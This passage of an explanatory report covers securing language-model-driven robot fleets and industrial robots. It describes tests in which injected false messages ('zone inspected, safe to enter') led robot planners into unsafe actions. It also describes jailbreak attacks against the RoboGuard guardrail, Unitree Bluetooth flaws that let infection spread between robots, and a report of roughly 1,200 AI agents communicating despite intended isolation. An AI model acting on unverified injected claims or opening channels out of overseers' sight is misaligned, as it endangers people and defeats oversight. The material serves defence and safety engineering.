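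3. The model selects the tasks that are ready and writes program code for them. The code calls functions that engineers supplied for setting goals, allocating them to robots and planning paths.
4. The robots run the code until a task ends or a set condition occurs, such as a robot coming within a metre of a forbidden region. The model then updates the tree and writes new code.

Across nine missions, LAN2CB succeeded 78% of the time, or 93% when it first put the mission description into a standard template. It was also run on real robots. A model that misreads the mission can misdirect every robot, but the robots don't converse, so one robot cannot directly pass a false statement to the others.

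In other systems, each robot has a model of its own. At every step, software gathers the instruction, the robot's observations, a description of what it can do, the conversation so far and any new messages. Call this input x and the model g. The model then produces an action, u, and sometimes a message, m:

(u, m) = g(x)

The action comes from a fixed list that includes move, inspect and switch on the camera. Ordinary software reads the action and passes it to the robot's control system, which drives the motors.

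The model can receive, as text, both a robot's own inspection result and another robot's statement about the same place. It may treat them differently, but no fixed rule makes it do so. By contrast, the PLC that let in one arm at a time followed fixed rules about which signals to accept.

### One false statement, three routes

Suppose robot A sends the message "zone inspected, safe to enter" about zone 2, although nobody has inspected it. Robots B and C have instructions to stay out until someone inspects it. The message's route depends on how engineers divided up the planning.

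In *peer dialogue*, the robots take turns sending messages, and each plans for itself. If robot A tells robots B and C that zone 2 is clear, that statement becomes part of B's input. B's model may then output a move into zone 2 and a message telling C that the zone is clear. C now has two messages that agree, but both are based on A's single statement.

With a *central first plan*, one model drafts a plan for the team, and the robots settle the details in dialogue. Suppose the plan reads "B and C extend the patrol to zone 2 after inspection". A's statement then appears to complete a step of the plan. This gives B and C a reason to act on the statement, although the central model neither made it nor reviews it.

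A *central planner that takes feedback* stays involved throughout, and the robots do not message one another. A sends its statement to the planner, which may revise the plan and order B into zone 2. Engineers can therefore check every claim in one place. But the order does not have to mention A or the inspection, so B may have nothing to check. One mistake by the planner can also misdirect several robots.

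### How often false claims led to unsafe actions

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three arrangements with false claims. It reports results from simulated teams of three to nine robots and leaves validation on larger teams of real robots to future work. Most of the simulated robots were four-legged Unitree Go2s. One task used small drones, and no task used arms or humanoids.

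The five tasks were patrolling assigned zones in a warehouse, respecting camera restrictions in a hospital, escorting hazardous cargo in formation, patrolling a warehouse with ground robots and drones, and matching items to suitable carriers. Three language models were used: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. The team chose GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3 to reflect the models behind commercial Go2 robots. All three date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may respond differently.

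An outside attacker could only talk to one robot. An inside attacker controlled one robot and could send messages in its name. Neither could alter the models, the central planner or the software that drives the motors. Network authentication would not be enough to stop either attacker, because it proves which robot sent a message but not that the claim in it is true.

The study's percentages count different things:

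- The *endorsement rate* applies to outside attacks. It is the share of cases in which the first robot passed the claim to its team and at least one other robot accepted it, repeated it or acted on it.
- The *activation rate* covers only endorsed cases in which the attack continued. It is the share in which later messages led to an unsafe action, a bypassed constraint or a further relay. A rate of 100% therefore does not mean that every case ended in an unsafe action.
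- *Information uptake* is the share of delivered messages whose claim the receiving robot accepted, forwarded or used.
- The *action score* measures violations. Each task has a list of possible violations, such as one forbidden crossing per robot. A violation scores up to 1 for severity, and the score counts for more if the claim passed through several robots first. The total is then divided by the number of violations on the list.

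For example, suppose five of six patrol robots leave their zones. Four leave after a direct message, and each has a weight of 1. The fifth leaves after the claim reaches it in two steps, so it has a weight of 2. The action score is (4 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1, even though one robot stayed in its zone. Hospital camera violations also get extra weight because the robot has to move into place first.

The paper's summary gives headline figures for each arrangement, but they come from different measures. For peer dialogue, it reports 96.7% endorsement and 100% activation, both averages from tests without safety rules in the models' instructions. The 97.8% for the central first plan matches an action score of 44 out of 45 in the patrol with drones. The 88.3% for the planner with feedback matches 53 of 60 possible violations by GPT-3.5-Turbo in the matching task, also without safety rules. With the rules, that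 model scored 23 out of 60, or 38%.

Averages of the published action scores allow a fairer comparison:

| Arrangement | Tasks | Outside attacker, with safety rules | Inside attacker, with safety rules | Outside attacker, no safety rules | Inside attacker, no safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer dialogue | Warehouse patrol, hospital, cargo escort | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Central first plan | Patrol with drones, item matching | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
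| Central planner with feedback | Patrol with drones, item matching | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that peer dialogue spreads unsafe claims most readily, but they tested it on different tasks from the other two arrangements, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. The two arrangements with a central planner were tested on the same tasks, which makes their comparison sounder. Against an outside attacker and with safety rules in place, the average was 0.58 with a central first plan and 0.16 with feedback.

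The score also depended heavily on the task. With a central first plan, the same rules and an outside attacker, it averaged 0.88 in the patrol with drones and 0.28 in item matching. Matching requires robots to inspect items and keep consistent handover records, so they have something to check a claim against.

In one row of the table, the inside attacker scored lower than the outsider despite having more access. But the outsider's score includes violations by the robot it talked to, while the insider's leaves out the robot it controlled.

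Using a more capable model helped, but not reliably. With safety rules in place, GPT-4o averaged 0.36 against outside attackers, compared with 0.51 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.57 for Qwen3 (lower scores are better). In the cargo escort, though, GPT-4o scored 0.73 and GPT-3.5-Turbo only 0.33.

Safety rules worked much better against unsafe requests than against false claims. The team scored each model out of 100 on how well it handled unsafe objectives given to it directly, and adding the rules raised the average from about 66 to 91. Qwen3 scored 98 on this test in the warehouse patrol, but an outside attacker's claims still led to an average of 5.6 of the six possible zone violations. A model can refuse an instruction to leave its zone and still output the same move after receiving a message that the next zone is clear.

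Sending every message through a planner helps only if the robots have no other way to exchange text. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 software agents at OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages and files although the company had meant to isolate them. Engineers therefore need to test whether robot planners on shared computers are isolated from one another. The report does not show that robots would do the same as the OpenAI agents. Those agents could write and run their own commands, while a planner limited to a short list of actions has far fewer ways to open a new channel.

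### Labels for claims that nobody has checked

Huang and colleagues also tested a *claim provenance and verification gate*, software that checks a message before another robot or the planner uses it. The gate looks for supporting evidence, such as a local inspection or a verified record from the planner, and then marks the claim as verified, contradicted, unverified or in need of a local check.

Verified messages pass unchanged, while unverified ones pass with a warning that the claim does not prove that a zone is clear or that anyone has authorised an action. In the example, B would still receive A's statement about zone 2, with a warning that no evidence supports it. B's model could then have B inspect the zone, but it could also ignore the warning and send B in.

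The team tested the gate only with Qwen3, on one task per arrangement, with safety rules in place and three runs for each setting. The violation rate in these tests is the share of cases with at least one violation, so it can't be compared with the action scores above.

| Arrangement and task | Attacker | Violation rate without the gate | Violation rate with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Outside | 93.3% | 44.4% |
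| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Inside | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| Central first plan, patrol with drones | Outside | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Central first plan, patrol with drones | Inside | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Central planner with feedback, item matching | Outside | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Central planner with feedback, item matching | Inside | 38.9% | 16.7% |

On average, the gate cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%, and the number of distinct violations fell from 81 to 45. In some settings, though, the robots repeated false claims more often with the gate. Huang and colleagues think this happened because a robot can pass on a claim while noting that nobody has verified it.

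A rate of 36.6% is far too high for a protection against injury. If three false claims each had that chance of causing a violation, independently of one another, the chance of at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − 0.366)³ ≈ 75%

The remaining violations show the limit of a warning that leaves the choice to the model. A stricter gate could refuse the move until an inspection record or a sensor reading supported the claim, much as a PLC withholds "OK to enter", but this would cause delays. In the peer-dialogue test with an outside attacker, the gate verified only 28 of 131 messages. Many of the others came from the attack, but a strict gate would also hold back true statements that lacked evidence. The published results do not measure how the gate affects ordinary work.

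An inside attacker who controls the robot that carries out an inspection may also falsify the inspection record. The evidence then has to come from something that robot cannot change, such as a fixed sensor or a second robot's inspection. Huang and colleagues recommend that each claim include its source, its evidence, who authorised it, what area it covers and how recent it is. Recency matters because a zone that was clear ten minutes ago may not be clear now.

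### Blocking plans that break a rule

RoboGuard, described by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks the plan instead of the message, and it can overrule the planner:

1. Engineers write general rules, such as "do not harm people", and describe what the robot can do.
2. While the robot works, a second language model reads those rules and the robot's current map. It does not see the user's instructions, so a malicious request cannot reach it directly.
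3. This model converts the rules into formulas about particular actions.
4. A conventional program compares the proposed plan with the formulas. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

For example, if the map shows a person in region 2, the second model might write

G ¬goto(region_2)

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means that the robot must never go to region 2. The program can check this exactly, regardless of any reasons the planner generated for the plan.

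Ravichandran and colleagues tested the safeguard RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit. They tried each request in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 tests per type of attack. The strongest attack prepared in advance made the planner produce an unsafe plan in 92.3% of tests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the internal state of both the safeguard and the map. RoboGuard also allowed all the safe tasks in the test.

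In physical tests on one wheeled Clearpath Jackal, the same kind of attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with RoboGuard running. With so few requests, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%.

The program guarantees that a plan obeys the formulas, but not that the formulas are right. Some failures occurred because the second model did not identify a danger, such as the use of a hammer as a weapon. When the team had this model write the formulas without first reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

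RoboGuard was tested against harmful instructions to a single robot and the gate against false claims within a team, so RoboGuard's 2.3% and the gate's 36.6% do not show that RoboGuard is the better defence against false claims. Ravichandran and colleagues note that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures. In one of their examples, the map at first contained no person, so RoboGuard added a restriction only after the robot had found somebody.

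If software copied a false claim such as "zone inspected, safe to enter" into B's map, RoboGuard might approve a move that it would otherwise have blocked. The two safeguards could work together, with a gate that keeps unverified claims out of the map and a rule checker that blocks unsafe plans, but neither study tested that combination.

### The robots that followed Erbai "home"

A widely shared 53-second video from China seems to show one robot persuading others by conversation. According to SAYS's *You Working Overtime?*, it was recorded in August 2024 and released on 9 November. In the video, a small robot called Erbai rolls up to larger robots in a darkened exhibition hall. It asks one whether it is working overtime and whether it will go home. The larger robot replies that it has no home, and Erbai invites it along. About a dozen robots then follow Erbai towards the exit.

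The fullest account is a South China Morning Post report, published in The Star as *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* (2024). It names the maker as Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, which said the scene was part of an experiment. The developer, Mao Feifei, said he had programmed the robots to treat "home" as the hall's exit and to head there when told to "go home". Hai Wei, also of the company, said a human developer had asked Erbai to bring the robots "home". She added that the conversation was unrehearsed and produced by generative AI.

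These statements separate the parts of the scene:

| Part of the scene | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The encounter and its goal | Staged | The company's description of an experiment and its instruction to Erbai |
| The move to the exit after "go home" | Scripted | The developer's description of the programming |
| The wording of the conversation | Improvised by a model | The company's statement, without independent confirmation |

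Other accounts are less clear about how Erbai gained access to the larger robots. Deccan Herald reports that a Shanghai robotics company confirmed the "kidnapping" and said Erbai had gained access to its robots' internal protocol and permissions. It also says that Erbai's manufacturer called the scene a staged test but had not expected the robots to follow. If Mao programmed the response to "go home", somebody must have arranged access to the larger robots before the conversation began. The reports do not establish whether the Shanghai company approved every part of the test.

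Some secondary reports disagree on basic facts. NDTV names Unitree Robotics as Erbai's maker and places the showroom in Zhejiang, the province where Hangzhou Erbai is based. The South China Morning Post's account is more credible because it quotes named members of the company.

According to the company, engineers specified both the signal and the response, which would make the walk to the exit scripted coordination. The improvised talk about overtime may have had no effect on it. Engineers could test this by repeating the conversation without the programmed command, then giving the command without the conversation, but none of these reports describes such a test.

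## Malicious code that spreads between robots, and network controls against it

According to the company, the robots that followed Erbai carried out a command that its developer had programmed. An attacker who *compromises* a robot, or breaks into it, can add commands that neither the developer nor the operator approved. A compromise is most serious when the attacker gains *root* access, the highest level of control over a computer, because they can then change almost any software on the robot.

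A *worm* is malicious code that copies itself from one machine to the next. Once a person has started it, it may spread without further instruction. A compromise changes how a robot's software responds to other machines, so an infected robot may stop responding to its fleet manager.

### UniPwn: one key for every robot

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The flaws were in the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. The robots did not properly check what they received over this connection, so a nearby attacker could gain root access.

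Encryption should have kept strangers off the link, but Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that every robot contained the same keys. Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them on another. An infected robot could also use them on other robots, since it already had the keys and a Bluetooth radio.

This is why the researchers warned that infected robots could form a *botnet*, a group of machines under an attacker's control. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, also describes the spread as possible.

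Soon afterward, other researchers at GEEKCon 2025, a hacking competition in Shanghai, used short-range wireless signals from a hijacked robot to infect a second robot that was offline, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*.

Unitree was slow to fix UniPwn. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure notice from the security group AHA!, the researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates still did not remove the flaw.

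### UniBLEed: two robots in one room

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the G1. The attacker needed the target robot's key, but Unitree's cloud service gave it to anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. Using the key and other flaws in the robot's software, Laflamme gained root access from within Bluetooth range.

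The researcher reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested the spread on only two, both in the same room. That test shows that one robot can infect another, but without a third robot it could not show whether the infection would keep spreading or how fast. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) nevertheless describes the attack as spreading from robot to robot "and so on indefinitely".

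Unitree added the missing ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, before Laflamme published. The check blocks the attack as he demonstrated it, so an attacker now needs an account tied to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Unitree also paid Laflamme $5,000, and he called the collaboration close to ideal (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

Laflamme reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws in the robot itself, but The Hacker News could not verify which firmware (built-in software) release, if any, contained them. HOL's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* (2026), a tracker entry for one of the two flaws, still listed no reported fix and no known use by attackers when HOL checked its sources on 11 October.

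| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU; nobody has confirmed others |
| Weakness in the keys | All robots shared the same keys | The cloud service gave a robot's key to people who did not own it |
| Spread in the researchers' own tests | None reported | One robot to one other |
| Repair | Unitree announced fixes, but updates available on 7 October 2025 did not work | Unitree repaired the cloud service; fixed firmware remains unverified |

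On 24 October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in recent Go2 firmware, again with no known use by attackers.

### Earlier attacks on factory robots

Unitree's robots differ from typical factory arms. An engineer quoted in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) said that about 80% of the company's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024. Manufacturers often left on developer functions, such as remote login, that makers of mature products usually turn off. An arm in a factory cell usually connects to a PLC by cable and may have no Bluetooth radio.

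However, factory arms also have security flaws. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) examined an ABB arm and its controller and showed that an attacker could exploit software flaws to make the arm less accurate, alter its program or mislead the operator about its state. A compromised robot could spoil products or injure someone who believed it had stopped.

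Two years later, *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) described Akerbeltz, a research prototype that locked a Universal Robots arm and encrypted its files. *alurity, a toolbox for robot cybersecurity* (2020) examined ABB's controller again, assuming that an attacker had already taken over another computer on the same network. In these tests a person attacked a particular robot or controller, and no arm infected another on its own.

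*Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes attacks that come closer to spread within a plant. The researchers attacked a simulated factory that used the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of robot software. In one attack, a poorly protected robot controller gave them a way into the network that the other robots used. They concluded that ROS at the time could hardly guarantee security without additional measures.

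### When an outbreak dies out

Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on R, the average number of robots that each infected robot infects. If an infected robot comes within range of c others, and a share v of them is vulnerable, then

R = c × v

If each infected robot reaches eight others and a quarter of those are vulnerable, R is 8 × 0.25 = 2. The first robot infects two, those two infect four, and after four rounds the expected total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 infected robots.

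If the operator limits each robot to three contacts, R falls to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The expected total, including the first robot, is then

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4

The outbreak tends to die out because each round is smaller than the last, although by chance it could infect more than four robots. Even when R is 2, there is a 10% probability (0.75⁸) that none of the first eight robots is vulnerable and so the worm never gets past the first machine.

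The model makes four assumptions:

- Every attempt on a vulnerable robot succeeds.
- Vulnerable robots are spread evenly through the fleet.
- Each infected robot meets robots that the worm has not yet reached.
- Nobody repairs or isolates a robot during the outbreak.

The third assumption fails if nine robots stay in one room, because the first robot infects the two vulnerable ones and the worm then has no new targets. Robots that travel between buildings fit the assumption better.

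The second assumption can make the estimate too optimistic. Operators often buy many robots of one model and install the same firmware on them all. If every robot is vulnerable, R is 8 with eight contacts and still 3 with three. To bring R below 1 with eight contacts, the operator would have to patch enough robots to reduce the vulnerable share to less than 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%.

These numbers are invented, and neither UniPwn nor UniBLEed provides measured values to replace them. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real spread would depend on how operators configure, patch and use their robots.

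### How Bluetooth bypasses the plant firewall

A *firewall* checks traffic between two networks and blocks anything its rules do not allow. Suppose robot A, a humanoid in a visitor centre, uses the guest Wi-Fi, while robot B works on the factory floor behind the plant's firewall. Both have a Bluetooth flaw, and an attacker has infected A.

1. A tries to reach B through the guest network. The traffic arrives at the firewall, which blocks it.
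2. A comes within Bluetooth range of B and transmits directly from its own radio to B's. The signal does not pass through the guest network or the firewall.
3. B becomes infected. It is already on the factory network, so its traffic to other machines there does not cross the outer firewall either.

A second firewall between the robots and the PLCs could still stop the worm from spreading further. A visitor's laptop or a robot returning from repair could take the place of A. AHA! describes a more direct attack, in which someone takes control of one robot and walks it towards others.

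Before the repair, blocking internet access might have interrupted UniBLEed, because the attack had to request a key from the cloud. It would not have stopped an attacker who already had the key. UniPwn did not need to request keys because every robot contained them.

An attacker can also reach many robots over the internet without any of them infecting another. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu, Xu and Xiao) reports a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let the researchers take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. A firewall that blocks the robots' connections to the cloud does help against this kind of attack.

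### Taking inventory and dividing the network

An operator first needs an *asset inventory*, a current list of every device, its software and its connections. NIST's 2023 guide to operational technology security treats this list as a starting point for managing risk. A robot's entry should include its exact model, hardware revision, firmware version and every radio.

UniBLEed shows why such detail matters. Хакер lists the affected firmware as versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on one hardware revision, whereas INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers all versions up to 1.5.2. An entry that reads only "Unitree humanoid" would not be enough to tell whether a robot is at risk. Keeping an older version would not protect a robot, because AHA! found UniPwn in G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4.

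The operator can then divide the plant into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and *conduits*, which are the controlled connections between them. IEC 62443, the international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, uses these terms. Part 3-2 covers the division and recommends separating safety equipment, wireless devices and temporarily connected devices, such as a technician's laptop, from other equipment.

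For example, a warehouse might have one zone for mobile robots, another for the PLCs, a third for safety controllers and a fourth for remote maintenance. An infected robot could then reach other robots in its zone but would have to pass through a conduit to reach a PLC. Smaller zones reduce c in the spread model, but they limit only network traffic, so they do not change how many robots are within Bluetooth range.

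A single robot may need more than one network zone. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an attack on a mobile transport robot used in industry. The robot's safety controller was on the same internal network as its Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a default password. Through the hotspot, an attacker could alter the controller so that the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them, and could also disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw. A network boundary inside the robot, between the hotspot and the safety controller, would have made the controller much harder to reach.

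Engineers also need a list of permitted messages for each conduit. For a VDA 5050 robot, a strict list allows only the fleet manager's orders and the robot's state reports, so it blocks direct network traffic between robots and connections to unknown servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator, traffic that a strict list would block.

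Such a list controls who may send which type of message. A permitted message may still carry malicious data that exploits flaws in how the receiving software handles it, so that software also has to check the length and format of what it receives.

### Confirming which robot sent a message

A list that identifies robots only by network address is weak, because another machine can use the same address. A stronger method gives each robot its own secret key and a *certificate*, a signed file that links the key to that robot. When the robot connects, it uses the key to answer a new mathematical challenge. The fleet manager checks the answer against the certificate without receiving the key.

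The two Unitree cases show different ways this can fail. In UniPwn, the robots shared keys, so the secret from one robot worked on all of them. In UniBLEed, the cloud service released a valid key to an unauthorized person. The operator or manufacturer therefore has to protect each key from the day the factory installs it until the robot is sold or scrapped.

A robot's *middleware*, the software that carries messages between its programs and often between robots, also needs identity checks. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), which covers the first of Laflamme's two flaws, describes a bridge from the network into the G1 EDU's middleware that required no authentication. Anyone who reached the bridge could send control messages to programs inside the robot.

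ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, can authenticate each program, restrict which messages it may send and encrypt them. Engineers have to turn these functions on and write the permissions. A camera program, for example, needs permission to publish images but not to command motors. If an attacker compromises only that program, the other programs will reject any motor commands it sends.

Authentication cannot fully protect the fleet from an infected robot. The robot still holds its genuine key, so its messages pass the identity check until the operator revokes its certificate. An authenticated sender's claims can also be false, as the tests with language-model planners showed.

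### Turning off unused radios

Operators can reduce how many robots a worm can reach by switching off radios they do not need. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to disable Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network, IEEE Spectrum reports. He added that securing one of these robots properly required hacking it first. A factory should therefore ask before buying a robot whether it can disable each radio without losing the warranty or the ability to install updates.

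Turning off Bluetooth in software gives limited protection, since an attacker with root access may be able to switch the radio back on. Removing the radio module or using a physical switch is more reliable. If the robot needs Bluetooth only for initial setup, a technician could do this in a shielded room before sending the robot to the factory floor.

Disabling one of a robot's radios may leave another open to attack. heise's *39C3*, a report on a security conference in December 2025, describes a flaw in the G1's separate radio remote control. The link had no encryption and very weak authentication, and researchers used it to take control of a robot. According to heise, Unitree told them it could fix the flaw only in the next hardware generation. Owners of existing robots can disconnect the receiver, if possible, or keep the robot where strangers can't come within radio range.

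### Detecting, isolating and restoring an infected robot

Factory networks are easier to monitor than office networks because their machines repeat the same exchanges all day. Engineers can record normal traffic and set an alarm for exceptions, such as a robot that contacts a new server or opens a connection to a neighbouring robot. Ordinary network monitors do not record Bluetooth, so a site with Bluetooth-equipped robots also needs radio receivers on the factory floor to pick up that traffic.

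Some signs of an attack would appear in ordinary fleet data. Laflamme's method made the target robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. In a VDA 5050 fleet, a robot that switched networks this way would normally lose its connection and trigger its "last will" message. Many harmless faults trigger the same message, so a technician would have to compare it with other records. Those records should be on a separate computer, because an attacker with root access can alter logs stored on the robot.

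Engineers who suspect an infection have to isolate the robot. Blocking its Wi-Fi is not enough if its Bluetooth radio still works, and a VDA 5050 robot would keep driving to the end of its released route after losing Wi-Fi. It is safer to keep that route clear, stop the robot through its safety circuit, then switch it off and move it away from other robots.

Stopping the whole fleet by network command is a cruder option. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) warns that this would be prone to problems if an attacker had already compromised a robot. That robot might ignore the command, and if any robot could issue it, the attacker could also use it to stop production at will.

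Recovery then takes several steps:

1. Engineers save a copy of the infected software for investigation.
2. They reinstall the robot's software from a trusted copy over a cable. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that malicious code could disable firmware updates without the owner's knowledge, so an ordinary wireless update may not remove it.
3. They replace the robot's keys and passwords, and revoke the old certificate.
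4. They patch the original flaw, or disable the connection that the worm used.
5. They check every robot that was within range before returning any of them to service.

Skipping the last two steps could let a neighbouring robot reinfect the restored one. The trusted copy also needs a valid digital signature, even if it is encrypted. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update that the robot would then trust, although nobody had publicly documented a way to deliver an altered update.

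### Delay, old machines and expired certificates

Suppose authenticating a message takes 0.2 milliseconds. A motor control loop that runs 1,000 times a second has 1 millisecond per cycle, so the check would use a fifth of it. The same delay is negligible for a fleet manager that updates an order once a second. Engineers can therefore authenticate messages on the fleet link and protect the motor loop physically, for instance by keeping its cables inside a locked cabinet.

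Older machines are harder to protect because an arm may work for decades with a controller that cannot check a certificate. Engineers can put a small computer called a *gateway* in front of the controller to authenticate incoming messages and pass on only permitted ones. However, anyone who connects to the cable between the gateway and the controller can still send commands to the arm. Replacing the controller removes that weakness, but it costs more and may require new safety tests.

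Remote maintenance shortens repairs but also gives outsiders a route into the plant's network. The operator can keep the connection closed by default and open it only for a named technician, to one machine, for a limited time. The technician should connect through a monitored computer in its own network zone. These precautions slow urgent repairs, because somebody on site has to approve each connection, even at night.

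Expired certificates can stop a fleet even when the robots are working properly. Suppose an operator issues one-year certificates to 200 robots on the same day, and the renewal system then fails. All 200 certificates expire together, the fleet manager rejects the robots' messages, and each robot stops at the end of its released route. If the fleet normally completes 40 tasks a minute, a two-hour repair leaves 4,800 tasks undone. A computer with a wrong clock can cause a similar stoppage by treating valid certificates as expired.

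Spreading the renewals over 50 weeks would limit a failure in any one week to four robots. Starting each renewal a month early would give technicians time to fix the problem before anything stops. Another option is to accept expired certificates for a few days, but this gives an attacker with a stolen key more time to use it.

IEC 62443 addresses this conflict in Part 3-3, under which security measures should not impair a plant's essential functions unless a risk assessment supports doing so. In practice, a robot with an expired certificate may be blocked from accepting new orders, but its emergency stop must continue to work.

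## Safety functions that work whatever the robot's software decides

An emergency stop has to work even on a robot that has an expired certificate, has installed a bad update, has accepted a false message or has been infected by a worm. Engineers therefore use protections that do not depend on why the robot is moving. A fence keeps people out of an arm's reach. A laser scanner detects a person's legs, and a *safety controller*, a computer that runs only safety logic, stops the arm. The scanner and controller need no information from the policy, language model or fleet manager that chose the movement.

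The scanner, the controller and the parts that halt the arm together perform a *safety function*, which engineers design to a stated reliability because its failure would raise the risk of injury. Safety functions limit where a robot moves, how fast and with how much force. They do not prevent mistakes within those limits, such as a dropped screw or a needless detour. They also cannot be relied on to protect people if an attacker can alter them, as on the transport robot with the poorly protected hotspot.

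### From a hazard to a tested stop

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. A new edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces, the program and the surrounding machines (ISO, 2025).

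For a cell in which an arm loads a machine, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse. Here, the arm could crush someone against the machine.
2. They judge how severe the injury could be, how often people come near and whether a person could get out of the way.
3. They remove the hazard if they can, for instance by moving the machine farther from the arm. Otherwise they choose a guard or a safety function.
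4. They set the reliability that each safety function needs.
5. They build the cell and validate it. They measure how long the arm takes to stop, put a test object in the scanner's field and disconnect cables to check that the arm stops each time.

In step 4, engineers use a *performance level* (PL), a grade from a to e in which e is the most reliable. Part 2 contains a long list of safety functions with a default level for each. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives these examples:

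| Safety function | Effect | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous movements that a scanner or similar device guards against | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less | PL d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop unless a technician holds a switch in its middle position | PL d |
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous movements when somebody presses the button | PL c |

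The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four. It helps only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so engineers treat it as a backup to the automatic protections.

An engineer may depart from a default level after a more detailed risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex that lists these levels as informative, which would make it optional guidance. But ISO's contents list marks it as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it.

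The new edition also divides robots into two classes, according to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), an analysis of the final drafts. A Class I robot has at most 10 kilograms of moving mass and cannot exceed a speed of 250 millimetres per second or a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. It has to meet all three limits without help from its safety functions. A robot that could move at 1 metre per second is therefore in Class II even if software limits it to 250 millimetres per second.

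Class I robots need only PL b for their safety functions. This can limit the system an integrator later builds, because a safety function's reliability depends on every part that performs it. If the integrator combines a robot stop at PL b with a gripper stop at PL c without knowing their exact failure rates, the combined function reaches PL b at most. Ferraro and colleagues point out that a high-risk job would need extra equipment or a better robot.

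Two other requirements directly affect fleets. The first is *single point of control*, which ISO lists among the safety functions. It means that while a technician operates a robot from a hand-held control, no other source may start it moving. In a fleet, this function has to block start commands from the PLC, the fleet manager and every neighbouring robot. The second is a new cybersecurity clause, which applies only to the extent that an attack could affect safety. It would cover an attack that changed a speed limit, but probably not the theft of a production program. Other standards, such as IEC 62443, cover broader network protections.

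Further standards apply to mobile robots. ISO counts an arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot but excludes hazards from the platform's movement. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and the US standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. An integrator who mounts an arm on a vehicle still has to combine separate standards, a problem Bostelman and Marvel described in 2014. One hazard of the combination is that the arm might reach beyond the area the vehicle's scanner protects.

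### A person walks into a cell

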